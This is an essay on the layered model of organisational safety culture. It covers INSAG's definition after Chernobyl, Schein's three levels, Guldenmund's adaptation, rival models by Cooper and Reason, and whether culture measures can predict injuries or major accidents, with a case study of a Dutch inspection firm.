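# The layered model of organisational safety culture and whether it can predict accidents

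## What is safety culture, and where did the idea come from?

Safety culture is the part of an organisation's culture that shapes how its members notice, judge and handle danger. The term came into wide use after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, first in the nuclear industry and then in many others. Safety researchers borrowed an influential model from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, which divides a culture into three layers: things an observer can see, values that people state, and, beneath both, beliefs so taken for granted that people rarely state them. Companies and regulators care about these beliefs mainly because they hope to recognise a dangerous organisation before it has an accident. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do this, and the answer may well be different for minor injuries than for major accidents such as reactor explosions.

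### Chernobyl and the INSAG reports

On 26 April 1986 the operators of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test on a turbogenerator when a power surge destroyed the reactor. Four months later Soviet scientists presented their account at a meeting in Vienna. That September the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published a summary that used the phrase "safety culture".

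Cooper (2016), in *Navigating the Safety Culture Construct*, traces the term "safety culture" to press coverage of the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Journalists mostly used it to mean that some nations respect safety less than others. INSAG later applied the term to organisations, and its claim in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) to have coined it is nearly right.

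INSAG defined safety culture five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4 after its series number. It defined the term as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG meant this to cover both the framework that managers set up and the way staff at every level respond to it. Good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically.

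INSAG expected every plant manager to read this and reply, "But this is what we do already". So it added a long set of questions for organisations to ask themselves, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. INSAG's idea was that attitudes are intangible but produce tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes themselves. Most later safety culture assessment relies on some version of this idea. INSAG called it a "perception", offered it as a starting point, and gave no data to show that the signs are reliable.

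The definition is also incomplete. Attention should match a problem's significance, but someone has to judge how significant the problem is, and organisations that have accidents often get this wrong. Cooper quotes Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and called that judgement "the crux of the quandary".

In 1992 INSAG had to revise its account of the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet version of 1986 had blamed the accident almost entirely on operators who broke rules, but some of those rules did not exist. For instance, no rule had forbidden running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power. The Soviet experts had also left out a fault in the control rods. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, with water beneath it when the rod was fully withdrawn. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced that water, which briefly increased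 the reaction in the lower core instead of damping it. The operators had withdrawn almost all the rods, so the emergency shutdown was probably the final cause of the reactor's destruction. The fault had been discovered at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

Although the technical account had changed a great deal, INSAG kept its charge of deficient safety culture and extended it beyond the plant to the Soviet bodies that designed and regulated reactors. That seems fair, since people who learn of a fault like that and leave it alone are not giving it the attention it warrants. Still, readers should be a little wary of a concept that can fit either account of the same disaster. That flexibility makes it convenient for explaining disasters afterwards, but doesn't show that it can predict them.

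The idea nevertheless spread quickly. Official inquiries into the 1987 fire at King's Cross station in London and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform used it, according to Glendon and Stanton's *Perspectives on safety culture*. In the foreword to another INSAG report, published by the IAEA in 2002, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called safety culture a vital element of safety discussions in many industries. By 2016 the IAEA had changed the original wording from nuclear plant safety to "issues relating to protection and safety", according to *Safety culture* (2019) in ICRPaedia, an online reference on radiological protection.

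Other people preferred to write their own definitions. Cooper reports 51 definitions of safety culture and 30 of safety climate, a related term, citing a 2014 review by Trang Vu and Helen De Cieri of Monash University. Some of these definitions differ only in wording, but others differ in substance. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body RSSB, includes "the way we do things around here", "a set of attitudes, beliefs or norms" and a shared system of meaning through which people understand hazards. A researcher using the first definition would watch people work. One using the second might send out a questionnaire, and one using the third would probably need months of interviews and observation. Two studies of "safety culture" can therefore measure different things.

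### Culture and climate

Safety climate means the perceptions of safety that staff share at a given time, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. It is an older research topic than safety culture. In *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, Judge, Mosher and Simpson credit the first formal definition to Dov Zohar, who published a study of 20 Israeli factories in various industries in 1980. Zohar built a 40-item questionnaire on how much safe conduct seemed to matter at work. Employees of the same company tended to agree with one another. Without that agreement, a company's "climate" would be only an average of individual opinions. Companies with a better climate also had safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective.

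In Cooper's shorthand, safety culture is "the way we do safety around here" and safety climate is "what we think of safety right now".

An industrial organisation that Glendon and Stanton describe illustrates safety climate. Its staff filled in a 58-item questionnaire in 1994 and again in 1997, rating each item on a nine-point scale. Scores improved on seven of the eight topics, including communication, protective equipment and the adequacy of procedures, but staff still widely felt that they had too little time for their tasks and too few colleagues. These findings concern climate because they show what staff thought about safety in 1997 and how that differed from what they thought in 1994.

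At Chernobyl, the test schedule called for the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and the chief engineer approved it. They then left it off, with the reactor at half power, for much longer than they needed to. The IAEA panel concluded that this had no effect on the accident, but still took it as a sign of poor safety culture, because disabling a protective system seemed to be taken rather lightly, both by the operators and in the written procedures. Nobody at the plant had to say that they could do without their safety systems for a while. Outsiders inferred that belief from what people did and what nobody objected to, and they might have inferred it wrongly.

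Glendon and Stanton regard a climate survey as a snapshot of some aspects of culture, mostly the attitudes and perceptions in its middle range. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that researchers who use only a questionnaire have measured climate, whatever the study's title. Vu and De Cieri (2015), in *A review and evaluation of safety culture and safety climate measurement tools*, found 220 publicly available tools and concluded that most of those built to measure culture measure climate instead. Inspections have limits too. Soon after INSAG-4 appeared, the IAEA warned that even comprehensive checks on equipment, documents and procedures would not necessarily reveal how strong a safety culture was, because so much of it lies below the surface.

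### Injuries and major accidents

The word "accident" covers two different kinds of event. An occupational injury is harm to an individual worker from an everyday hazard, such as a fall from a ladder or a cut from a blade. A major accident is a rare event with many victims or widespread damage, such as an explosion, a blowout on an oil rig or the loss of a reactor. Cooper argues that safety culture has always been meant to prevent both. Even if that is the aim, success in preventing one kind is not necessarily evidence of success in preventing the other.

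Injuries and major accidents come from different hazards. Gloves, guard rails and tidy walkways prevent many injuries but do nothing about a corroding pipe or a disconnected alarm. The fault in the Chernobyl control rods could have existed for years without injuring anyone. A company may even come to focus on the smaller hazards, because monthly figures show injuries but not a slowly rising chance of explosion. Some habits, such as reporting mistakes or stopping work when unsure, plausibly help with both, so an injury rate is probably some clue to the risk of a major accident, though a weak one. When INSAG listed signs of a plant's safety in 1991, it chose measures more directly related to the reactor, including unplanned shutdowns, the backlog of pending work orders and the time that safety systems spent out of service.

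Major accidents are too rare for a plant's record to show quickly how dangerous it is. If one chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an explosion each year and another has a 1-in-100 chance, the first has a 99% chance of going ten years without an explosion (0.999¹⁰) and the second has about a 90% chance. Ten years without an explosion are therefore almost as likely at the more dangerous plant, although its yearly risk is ten times higher. Injuries give much faster feedback. If a plant normally has 20 a year and the underlying rate doubles, the managers will probably know within twelve months.

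### Something an organisation has, or something it is

People who study culture also disagree about what kind of thing it is. On the view Glendon and Stanton call functionalist, culture is something an organisation *has*. Managers can measure it, find its faults and engineer a better one. On the interpretive view, culture is something an organisation *is*. All its members create it together as they make sense of their work, no one group owns it, and an outsider can only try to understand it. Glendon and Stanton favour the interpretive view, and think that managers who try to change a culture quickly are likely to fail because they misunderstand what culture is.

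INSAG-4 mostly treats safety culture as something an organisation has. In *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, Guldenmund (2010) describes this version as "a kind of safety heaven that you either have or have not". He calls the marriage of safety and culture unhappy but prolific. He wants to study cultures without judging them, as anthropologists try to, but admits that this is awkward with safety because nobody is neutral about accidents.

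Cooper thinks each view informs the other, and that most of the dispute would become redundant if people accepted this and got on with preventing deaths. That seems sensible advice for a safety manager, but predicting accidents still requires a measurement that means the same thing at different plants. On the "has" view, getting one is a technical matter of building a good enough instrument. On the "is" view, researchers have to interpret what a crew takes for granted, and Guldenmund raises the possibility that a second researcher would reach a different interpretation.

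Researchers disagree about how to classify Schein's layered model. Glendon and Stanton count his work as interpretive. Noort (2015), in *Putting the culture back into safety culture*, places the same layers in a "pragmatic" approach, which treats culture as a feature of organisations that helps to produce outcomes. He thinks safety research already favours this approach too heavily.

### What it would mean to predict accidents

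Predictive validity is the degree to which a measurement taken now agrees with later outcomes. Vu and De Cieri distinguish it from concurrent validity, which researchers test by checking a questionnaire against something they expect to be related to it, without waiting for later outcomes. Zohar's comparison with the inspectors' judgements tested concurrent validity. It showed that workers and inspectors saw something similar in the same factories, which is encouraging, but it did not show that either group could predict which factory would have the next accident.

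Accidents change people's attitudes, so it matters whether a survey was done before or after one. If a researcher surveys a refinery a month after a fire and finds that staff distrust management on safety, the distrust may have existed before the fire and contributed to it, or the fire may have caused it. A survey from the year before would help to show which. The same concern applies when investigators look for signs of bad culture already knowing that an accident happened.

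A measure of safety culture has to come before the accidents it predicts, and it also has to add something to what people already knew. Suppose a haulage firm surveys its forty depots in January, counts injuries until December, and finds that the depots with the worst scores had twice as many as the others. If those depots handle the heaviest loads and also had twice as many injuries the year before, the firm could have made the same forecast from its old injury log without paying for the survey. To be useful, a culture score would have to predict which depots will have more injuries among those with similar work and similar injury records.

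Published standards for these tools are looser than that. Vu and De Cieri rated 206 tools and judged 18 satisfactory on reliability and validity. A tool could meet their criteria for validity (whether it measures what it should) by passing any one of five kinds of check, only one of which was a comparison with later outcomes. A questionnaire could therefore earn the top rating even if nobody had compared its scores with later injuries.

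Researchers can run the proper test for injuries because there are enough of them to count, but major accidents are harder to study. If a researcher assessed 200 plants of the safer kind imagined above, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an explosion per year, and followed them for five years, they should expect about one explosion. If it happened at a plant with a bad score, that could easily be luck.

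## What are the layers, and how do they connect?

Anyone who wants to test whether culture predicts accidents has to decide which part of the culture to measure. *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) divides culture into three levels by how visible they are to an observer: artefacts, espoused beliefs and values, and basic underlying assumptions.

An invented chemical plant can show how the layers differ. Every control panel has a poster beside it with the words "Anyone can stop the job". Managers repeat the phrase to new staff and workers say they agree with it, but nobody has stopped a job in eleven years.

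### Schein's three levels

Artefacts are everything a newcomer would see, hear and feel on meeting the group. Schein includes buildings, technology, clothing, organisation charts, published lists of values, observed behaviour and the stories people tell about the place. At the plant, the poster and the empty stoppage log are both artefacts.

Schein thinks artefacts are easy to observe but very difficult to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but nobody could tell from the buildings alone that the Egyptians used theirs as tombs and the Maya used theirs as both tombs and temples. Observers also tend to interpret artefacts through their own assumptions, so someone who associates informality with slacking will think a relaxed office is inefficient. Similarly, an inspector may take the empty log as a sign of fear, while the plant manager takes it as a sign of good planning.

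Espoused beliefs and values are what members say they think and what they say ought to happen. Some of these guide people's work, while others are company ideology, rationalisations or hopes for the future. Schein's example is Hewlett-Packard, whose "HP Way" espoused consensus and teamwork, although engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. At the invented plant, the espoused value is that safety comes before production and that any worker may act on this.

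Basic assumptions are beliefs that the group has stopped noticing as beliefs. People can agree to disagree about a value, but someone who doesn't share a basic assumption strikes the others as foreign or crazy. Suppose the plant's operators take it for granted that a competent person fixes a problem while the process is running. They would see this as what being good at the job means, not as a view about safety. An operator who notices an odd vibration in a pump therefore turns down the feed, watches the gauge and rings a friend in maintenance, but doesn't think of stopping the job.

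Schein illustrates this with a scene that he says is common among American managers in some Asian countries. A manager proposes a solution that a subordinate knows will not work. The subordinate takes it for granted that one never embarrasses a superior, so he stays silent or even reassures the manager. When the plan fails and the manager asks what he would have done, the subordinate can't answer without causing the embarrassment he was trying to avoid. Each finds the other's conduct incomprehensible because neither realises that they started from different assumptions. Schein's example is about management, and he gives no data on how often it happens, but the same silence in a control room could be very dangerous.

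### How a proposal becomes an assumption

Schein uses the example of a young business with falling sales to explain where assumptions come from. A manager says the company must advertise more. Her colleagues have never faced this situation together, so they treat this as her opinion, which they can question. They begin to share her belief that advertising works if she persuades them to try it, sales recover, and they all see this as a success. If advertising keeps working, the belief becomes an assumption, and they tend to forget they were ever unsure.

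Some beliefs can't be tested this way, such as moral beliefs or beliefs about things the group barely controls. People can still come to take them for granted through what Schein calls social validation, in which members confirm one another's beliefs. Members then judge a belief by how comfortable and free of anxiety they feel when they follow it. An assumption formed this way may have nothing to do with how well the group performs.

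Both routes are worrying where disasters are rare. Suppose the plant's operators first kept a vibrating pump running because a supervisor suggested it in a busy week, and each time they do so there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious fire. They could do it a hundred times and still have about a 90% chance of never seeing a fire (0.999¹⁰⁰). A hundred successes would surely be enough for the operators to learn from experience to treat the supervisor's suggestion as an assumption. Schein doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from his account, in which groups learn from the outcomes they see. A shortcut that cut someone's hand every month would probably not last long enough for anyone to take it for granted, because injuries give faster feedback.

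### Guldenmund's version for safety

Guldenmund adapted Schein's levels to safety in a review published in 2000. By then, safety researchers had written many questionnaires but very little theory, and the number of dimensions they reported for safety climate or culture ranged from two to 19. Guldenmund used the layers to work out what the questionnaires were measuring.

He puts attitudes in the middle layer, together with espoused values, and equates them with safety climate. He uses a definition from psychology, in which an attitude is a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favour or disfavour.

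An attitude has to be about something, and Guldenmund proposes four kinds of object:

- hardware, such as protective equipment and other physical safety measures;
- software, by which he means procedures, training and knowledge, not computer programs;
- people, such as managers, supervisors and colleagues;
- behaviour, such as working safely or talking about safety.

His summary table replaces behaviour with "risks", a label from an earlier model by Cox and Cox. The difference is small because their category covered risky behaviour and its regulation.

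An operator at the invented plant might never stop an unsafe job, even if he trusts the shutdown valve, finds the stop-work procedure clear, expects his supervisor to back him and thinks that doing so is responsible. He would still score well on all four kinds of object.

Guldenmund looks for the reason in the core, the basic assumptions, which he argues need not be about safety at all. If people in an organisation think written rules are futile, they will think safety rules are futile too. A researcher who asked only about safety would find the hostility to safety rules but miss the broader belief behind it. In a production company, people may value high output above all else, because the company would go broke without it, and they may break safety rules to achieve it.

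Guldenmund also uses Schein's list of the subjects of basic assumptions, which include truth, time, human nature and human relationships, and suggests what some of them might mean for safety. Assumptions about human nature might include the idea that some people are accident-prone. Assumptions about relationships might determine whether a worker may correct a colleague who is doing something unsafe. He thinks it is a good sign if some of an organisation's basic assumptions refer to safety, but offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

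### Where beliefs and behaviour belong

Writers on safety culture often list beliefs, espoused values, attitudes, artefacts and behaviours side by side, which makes them look like five layers. These five terms fit into Schein's three levels as follows.

| Term | Level | At the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Basic assumptions if nobody questions them; espoused beliefs if people state and debate them | Unstated: competent people fix problems while the process runs. Stated: safety comes first |
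| Espoused values | Espoused beliefs and values | Managers tell new staff that anyone can stop the job |
| Attitudes | Espoused beliefs and values, in Guldenmund's version | Operators agree in a survey that stopping an unsafe job is responsible |
| Artefacts | Artefacts | The posters and the empty stoppage log |
| Behaviours | Artefacts, though some versions list them separately | Operators keep a vibrating pump running |

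"Beliefs" is the most troublesome word because it can refer to either the most superficial things people say or the deepest things they take for granted. Survey questions about beliefs can capture only those that people are able to state.

Authors also disagree about which layer other items belong in. Schein counts a group's climate among its artefacts because he sees it as a product of the underlying assumptions, whereas Guldenmund puts safety climate in the middle layer. Schein also treats published lists of values as artefacts, but the US National Academies' report *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) puts mission statements and written policies with the espoused values. Guldenmund's summary table lists bulletins under both artefacts and espoused values.

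A safety poster belongs to two layers. The physical poster is an artefact, and its message is an espoused value. Researchers who want to score each layer separately would need to agree in advance on a rule for such cases, or two of them could score the same poster differently.

It is harder to say where behaviour fits. In a version of the model quoted by the National Academies, the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe list practices separately from assumptions, values and artefacts. They think culture is as much about what people do as about how they think. Schein is more cautious. In an earlier edition of his book, quoted by Guldenmund, he warned that a regular pattern of behaviour may come from the situation rather than from culture. The plant's operators, for example, might keep their pumps running because the stop button is forty metres away behind a locked door.

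### Agreement and conflict between layers

At a second hypothetical plant, the layers agree. A worker stops a job because she can't explain a reading, and her supervisor thanks her, even though nothing turns out to be wrong. Her colleagues say in a survey that they would have done the same. Everyone takes it for granted that a process nobody understands should not be running. An assessor who examined any one layer at this plant could form a fair idea of the others.

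At the first plant, the posters, the managers and the survey are all consistent, and only the behaviour doesn't match. The workers may sincerely approve of stopping unsafe jobs but never recognise one when they see it. According to Schein, basic assumptions define what people pay attention to and what things mean to them, so an operator may take the vibration as a test of his skill rather than a danger. A plant whose managers put up posters to satisfy an inspector has a different problem, even though it would have the same posters and the same empty log.

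Sometimes the conflict is smaller than it seems. At a third plant, crews might pause work several times a day to sort something out, without calling it a stoppage or logging it. The poster would then be accurate. To tell these plants apart, an assessor would at least have to watch the crews and talk to them.

### Which way the influence runs

Guldenmund's 2000 review treats the core, made up of basic assumptions, as the explanation for the layers around it. He calls these assumptions "explanatory variables par excellence" and says that managers should intervene only once they know their company's assumptions in detail.

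Cooper (2000), in *Towards a model of safety culture*, objected that models of this kind run in one direction, with core assumptions determining beliefs and values, which then determine behaviour and artefacts. Cooper pointed out that changes in behaviour often change attitudes too, so a model without that path leaves out how cultures develop.

His objection is fair to Guldenmund's layers but less so to Schein's theory as a whole. In the advertising example the influence runs inwards, since people act, see the result and form an assumption. Schein also describes influence running in a circle, an idea he takes from the management theorist Douglas McGregor. Managers who assume their staff are lazy impose tight controls, and the staff eventually behave as the managers expected.

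Guldenmund concedes some of this. In a footnote to the review, he admits that separating causes from effects is "rather theoretical" and that the layers probably interact in practice. In the introduction to his thesis, he suggests that if managers change some working conditions and repeatedly show that the change is good for safety, the culture will probably adapt. He bases this on dissonance theory, the psychological theory that people adjust their beliefs when these clash with what they do, but he doesn't report any test of the suggestion there.

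A new manager at the invented plant could try this by asking every crew to stop one job a week over some small doubt, accepting the lost production and letting them restart within the hour. After some years, some operators would never have known anything else. But crews might treat the weekly stop as a ritual to please her and keep fixing real problems with the process running. If Schein is right, the crews would have to see for themselves that stopping works, perhaps because one stop uncovers a blocked relief valve. He would also expect resistance, since people become anxious when someone questions a basic assumption and may distort what they see to avoid that anxiety. The change could also take a while. Guldenmund cites 1986 work by De Cock and colleagues, who found that organisational cultures stayed stable for at least five years.

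Two-way influence also makes surveys harder to interpret, because workers who report good safety attitudes may have come to approve of what they were already doing.

### Cooper's and Reason's alternatives

Cooper proposed a model without a hidden core. It has three elements (the person, their behaviour and the situation), and each influences the other two. He adapted it from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who held that these influences can differ in strength and take time to have an effect. Cooper gives each element its own kind of measurement:

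- questionnaires for people's attitudes and perceptions;
- observers with checklists for behaviour;
- audits and inspections for the situation, which includes policies, management systems and working conditions.

Cooper then matches these elements to Guldenmund's layers. He matches attitudes to the person and the outer layer to behaviour, which seems reasonable. He matches the core to the situation, arguing that an organisation's assumptions are reflected in its policies, structure and control systems, where an auditor can examine them. That makes the core much easier to measure, but the auditor may be measuring something else. At the invented plant, an auditor would find a clear written policy that anyone can stop the job, which conflicts with what operators take for granted. Also checking how far bonuses depend on output might reveal more. Cooper's model handles the direction of influence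 better than Guldenmund's and is easier to test, but it has much less to offer anyone who thinks the main danger lies in beliefs that have left no trace in the company's systems.

In 1997, the psychologist James Reason divided safety culture in another way. According to Cooper, Reason equates a safety culture with an "informed culture", which depends on four others. In a reporting culture, people report errors and near misses. This depends on a just culture, in which, the National Academies explain, nobody punishes them for unintentional mistakes. A flexible culture lets the organisation rearrange itself when it faces certain dangers, which requires a learning culture. Writers sometimes call these five "subcultures", but they are features that one organisation can have at the same time, not groups of people.

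A manager at the invented plant who used Reason's list would ask what happens to an operator who stops a job for no good reason, and whether anyone would hear about it. These questions are useful even without a theory of what the operators unconsciously assume. The National Academies say that Reason concentrates more on what a safety culture "has" and "does" than on what it "is", which they identify with Schein's shared assumptions. They say regulators in several countries have adopted the same emphasis. This makes sense because a regulator can order a company to set up a reporting system but can't order its staff to hold particular assumptions.

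### Can evidence refute the layered model?

Guldenmund asks whether researchers could ever reject the layered model in favour of another, and acknowledges the difficulty. The model fits whether or not the artefacts and espoused values match the core, because the outer layers may fail to express the core. It is therefore consistent with both a plant where workers often stop jobs and one where they never do.

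A model that allows every combination of layers gives no reason to expect one over another, so a mismatch between what a company says and what it does is not evidence that the model is correct.

In a study that Guldenmund discusses, the Dutch researcher Berends sorted workers' statements about safety into norms and beliefs and then ran a survey, in which the norms mostly appeared as distinct factors but the beliefs did not. Guldenmund says this was bound to happen because the norms are espoused values, while the beliefs are basic assumptions, which a questionnaire can't measure. He may be right, but if the beliefs had also appeared as factors, he could have reclassified them as espoused beliefs, so the result gives his model little support.

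Guldenmund answers the general problem by saying that the model is descriptive and gives structure to research. Researchers use it to build a theory about one organisation, and that theory can turn out to be wrong. He wants them to predict in which situations an assumption must be visible, and how, and then to check. Suppose a researcher concludes that the plant's operators equate competence with fixing things without stopping the job. Experienced operators should then be proud of the times they did so, and puzzled when a newcomer asks to stop a job. If they say instead that they gave up stopping jobs after a manager docked someone's bonus, fear is the better explanation, and the researcher was wrong about this plant, though the layered model would not be refuted.

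That is a reasonable defence of the model as a research guide, but a guide to where researchers should look is not evidence that the core causes people's behaviour, let alone accidents. Guldenmund makes a causal claim when he says that assumptions explain attitudes, and that claim needs its own evidence.

He suggests that to provide that evidence, researchers would have to show that certain assumptions occur together with incidents and accidents that have certain causes. They would need a fair number of case studies done in the same way, and in 2010 he reported that there were still not many. They would also have to specify in advance which behaviour counts, because otherwise a researcher whose prediction failed could dismiss the behaviour as a façade.

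### Does one organisation have one core?

So far the invented plant has had a single set of assumptions, but real organisations may not. Guldenmund takes three views of this from the organisational scholar Joanne Martin. On the integration view, an organisation has one substantial culture. On the differentiation view, it contains several subcultures. On the fragmentation view, people constantly have to make sense of what is going on, and this overshadows anything lasting that they share.

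His own position shifted somewhat. In 2000 he wrote that basic assumptions transcend groups and departments, which is close to the integration view. Ten years later he said his work drew on both integration and differentiation, and he kept the single core partly because it was a convenient way to organise data.

Schein's theory gives some reason to expect subcultures. Assumptions form when people solve problems together, and maintenance crews and control room operators solve different problems. People also bring assumptions from their education and occupation, so a plant's engineers may share more assumptions with engineers elsewhere than with the plant's operators. Cooper, drawing on earlier work by Williams and colleagues, gives the example of one department that puts safety before production, where people might assess the risks before every job, and another that puts production first,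 where people get round the safety rules to keep it going.

Some evidence is consistent with this, although it concerns perceptions rather than basic assumptions. Guldenmund cites a 1979 study by Jones and James of enlisted sailors on US Navy ships. They found it reasonable to combine individual answers into a score for a division with one function, such as navigation or maintenance, but combining them for a whole department or ship did not seem warranted.

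Cooper cites the risk psychologist Nick Pidgeon's argument that subcultures help an organisation cope with what it doesn't know, because different groups will interpret an emerging problem differently. For example, a maintenance crew that distrusts pumps may worry about a vibration that operators have learned to ignore.

For an assessor, though, they make it unclear what a single verdict on "the plant's culture" refers to. If the day shift stops a job every month and the night shift has never stopped one, a plant-wide average describes neither shift and could hide the one that most needs attention.

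## How do assessors infer beliefs that nobody states?

After choosing a group to study, such as a whole plant or only its night shift, an assessor can't ask the members for their basic assumptions, because any answer would be an espoused value. The assessor has to infer them from what people do and say. Schein calls this deciphering, and Guldenmund sets out a procedure for it in his thesis.

### The research cycle

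Guldenmund combines Schein's layers with a general model of research by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which scientists observe, form a theory, derive predictions and test them. For a study of culture, this becomes a cycle:

1. The researcher collects artefacts and espoused values related to safety.
2. She proposes basic assumptions that would explain them, looking especially at conflicts, such as a rule that nobody follows.
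3. She names other situations in which these assumptions must show themselves, and says how.
4. She checks whether they do.
5. She keeps, revises or drops each assumption, and goes round again if necessary.

At the invented chemical plant, the researcher might compare the poster with the empty stoppage log and propose that operators think competent people cope without stopping the process. If so, the operators should also be slow to call a specialist when an instrument fails, because that would mean admitting that they can't cope. If they call the specialist at once, the researcher has to reconsider her proposal.

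An assessor can stop collecting data when three conditions hold: more data no longer add anything to the analysis, the relevant group shares the assumptions she has inferred, and those assumptions are good enough to answer the question that prompted the study. The first condition can be met too early, because a researcher who visits only on weekday mornings will soon stop learning anything new and still know nothing about the night shift.

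### Collecting what people do and say

Researchers collect artefacts mainly by watching people work and reading documents. Guldenmund and a colleague kept a diary for three months during a project at two service departments of a Dutch steel company. Some workers claimed that supervisors hardly left their rooms and spent their time on e-mail and the internet, so the researchers checked at different times of day.

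Documents can be just as useful, depending on what researchers look for. In a 1994 study, Swuste and colleagues counted how often the word "safety" appeared in the minutes of team meetings, and used the count to argue that safety was low on the agenda. The count is a crude measure, because a crew can spend an hour discussing a leaking valve without using the word. At the steel company, the researchers instead classified what managers did after each accident, according to whether they removed the hazard, put a barrier in front of it, or gave the person at risk more protection. The results supported the researchers' view that these departments tended to blame victims and seldom fixed the underlying problem.

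Researchers identify espoused values by asking people why they do things as they do, in interviews, focus groups or questionnaires. Researchers who rely on only one method can misread the answers. In a questionnaire at the steel company, "communication about safety" scored higher than any other topic, which at first seemed a good sign. Interviews later revealed that workers had meant there was too much talk about safety and they were fed up with it.

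Conflicts appear when the researcher compares the two kinds of material. According to the safety manuals at a Dutch dairy factory, the company supervised all contractors' work. Ellenbroek and van den Hende watched the installation of a large new machine there in 2003 and saw no such supervision. The installation was a good test because a company that believed the statement would have had to act on it then.

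There is no set method for the next step, inferring an assumption from a conflict. Guldenmund calls it creative and rather subjective, and found few safety researchers who had described how they did it. One was S. D. Meijer, who studied two large Dutch construction companies for a 1999 doctoral thesis. He wrote out his observations and in-depth interviews in full, listed significant statements, and discussed the list with a rather critical insider. He then grouped the statements into patterns and contrasts to form a theory of the company's culture. Schein works with groups of employees, who list artefacts, explain them, and then, with his help, look for assumptions behind the artefacts and the explanations.

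Teams often want a standard checklist so that different observers record the same things. This makes observations more consistent, but observers may miss whatever the checklist leaves out. Guldenmund thinks this is a particular problem in companies with advanced safety systems, where "it is the little things that are telling" because training and rewards have taught people to do the obvious things correctly.

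### What researchers can learn from questionnaires

Questionnaires are the most popular tool in this field, but they capture only what people can state. Guldenmund points out in a 2007 evaluation, part of his thesis, that researchers learn from the scores what people say but not why, and have to interpret the scores along with the other evidence.

Researchers usually analyse questionnaire answers by looking for factors, which are groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. By 2007, reviewers had found a factor about management in roughly three-quarters of studies and one about the safety system in about two-thirds. But most researchers who tried to reproduce an earlier study's factors had failed, even in the same type of company. Guldenmund's explanation is that employees are mostly expressing one general judgement of how much management cares about their safety. That seems plausible,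 and the judgement would be useful for managers to know, but it isn't one of the basic assumptions in the layered model.

Individual answers also contain a lot of random noise, which averages out only in large samples, and the groups that share a culture are often small. In a crew of eight, one person who ticks 1 instead of 5 moves the crew's average by half a point. Researchers can pool crews to get a larger sample, but this may mix subcultures.

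The beliefs of a questionnaire's designers also matter, because respondents can answer only the questions the designers thought to ask. Guldenmund suggested basing the questions on nine processes that companies use to manage safety, including maintenance, staffing, procedures and communication. He suspected that auditing those processes would be a more efficient way to study values.

He still finds questionnaires useful because they are quick and let researchers compare departments, or the same department before and after a change. Their scores might also predict injuries, but that is a separate question. For deciphering assumptions, they are one source of raw material among several.

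### The service company

In 2007 Guldenmund tried several methods at once on a Dutch company with 484 staff. The company checked pipes, welds and other equipment for hidden faults, often with radioactive sources, without damaging the equipment. Its workers travelled to clients' sites, from greenhouses to petrochemical plants, alone or in small teams and mostly without a supervisor. A government agency had penalised the company for violations, and the chief executive wanted to know whether management's safety messages were reaching workers in the field.

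Guldenmund sent everyone a questionnaire, and 187 people (39%) returned it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored their departments at 2.76 for breaking rules and 3.52 for working in a safety-conscious way, so they thought their colleagues were fairly careful. Field workers who reported stricter control by supervisors also reported less rule-breaking. Guldenmund acknowledges that this link may exist partly because the same people were asked about both.

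He then held sessions with eight managers and thirteen employees, most of whom had worked in the field. They used Hearts and Minds, a rating exercise developed for the oil company Shell, to place their company on a five-level scale of safety culture from "pathological" to "generative". The employees rated it close to "reactive", the second-lowest level, at which a company acts on safety mainly after something has gone wrong. The managers rated it about one level higher.

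He also asked the employees to imagine the company had won an award and say what it was for. They suggested commitment, satisfied customers, large contracts and luck, but not safety.

Eleven interviews and several site visits provided background. The company gave its workers excellent protective equipment but then left them largely to themselves and rarely checked whether they followed the rules. When its safety department visited a site, workers felt criticised and local managers got a list of extra tasks. If a younger employee refused a job, the company was willing to send an older one.

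The questionnaire made the company look better than the rating exercise did. Guldenmund thought this was because the exercise mostly concerned formal safety management, while the questionnaire covered a range of perceptions. Managers and employees also disagreed about the company's level. He found that many managers had been thinking of large petrochemical clients, who imposed strict rules and demanded reports on incidents, while the employees had been thinking of smaller clients who did neither, so the two groups could both be right. He attributed the difference to an assumption that "the customer is always right", which led the company to be as strict about safety as each client wanted.

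This is the most convincing inference in the case, because it explains why sensible people described the same company differently. Guldenmund derived seven assumptions in all and arranged them under Schein's six subjects.

| Subject | Assumption | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reality and truth | The customer is always right | The client's demands set the standard of safety |
| Reality and truth | Nothing but the best | The company bought first-class protective gear and developed its own instruments |
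| Time | None | There was much time pressure, but it came from clients |
| Space | None | Conditions were often harsh, but workers didn't seem to mind |
| Human nature | We are independent and we like it this way | Workers often arranged their own day |
| Human nature | We are blue-collar workers | People played down rank and disliked authoritarian bosses |
| Human activity | We are individualists and work autonomously | People worked together only when the job required it |
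| Human activity | We accept things as they are | Workers took each site as they found it |
| Human relationships | Do your thing but don't touch mine | Staff at different levels mistrusted each other and kept to their own kind |

Some of these beliefs may in fact have been stated. Guldenmund says that the company had repeated the slogan about customers to its workforce for many years, and workers often mentioned their independence. The slogan implied that the client decides how safe a job should be, and this may be the belief that people took for granted.

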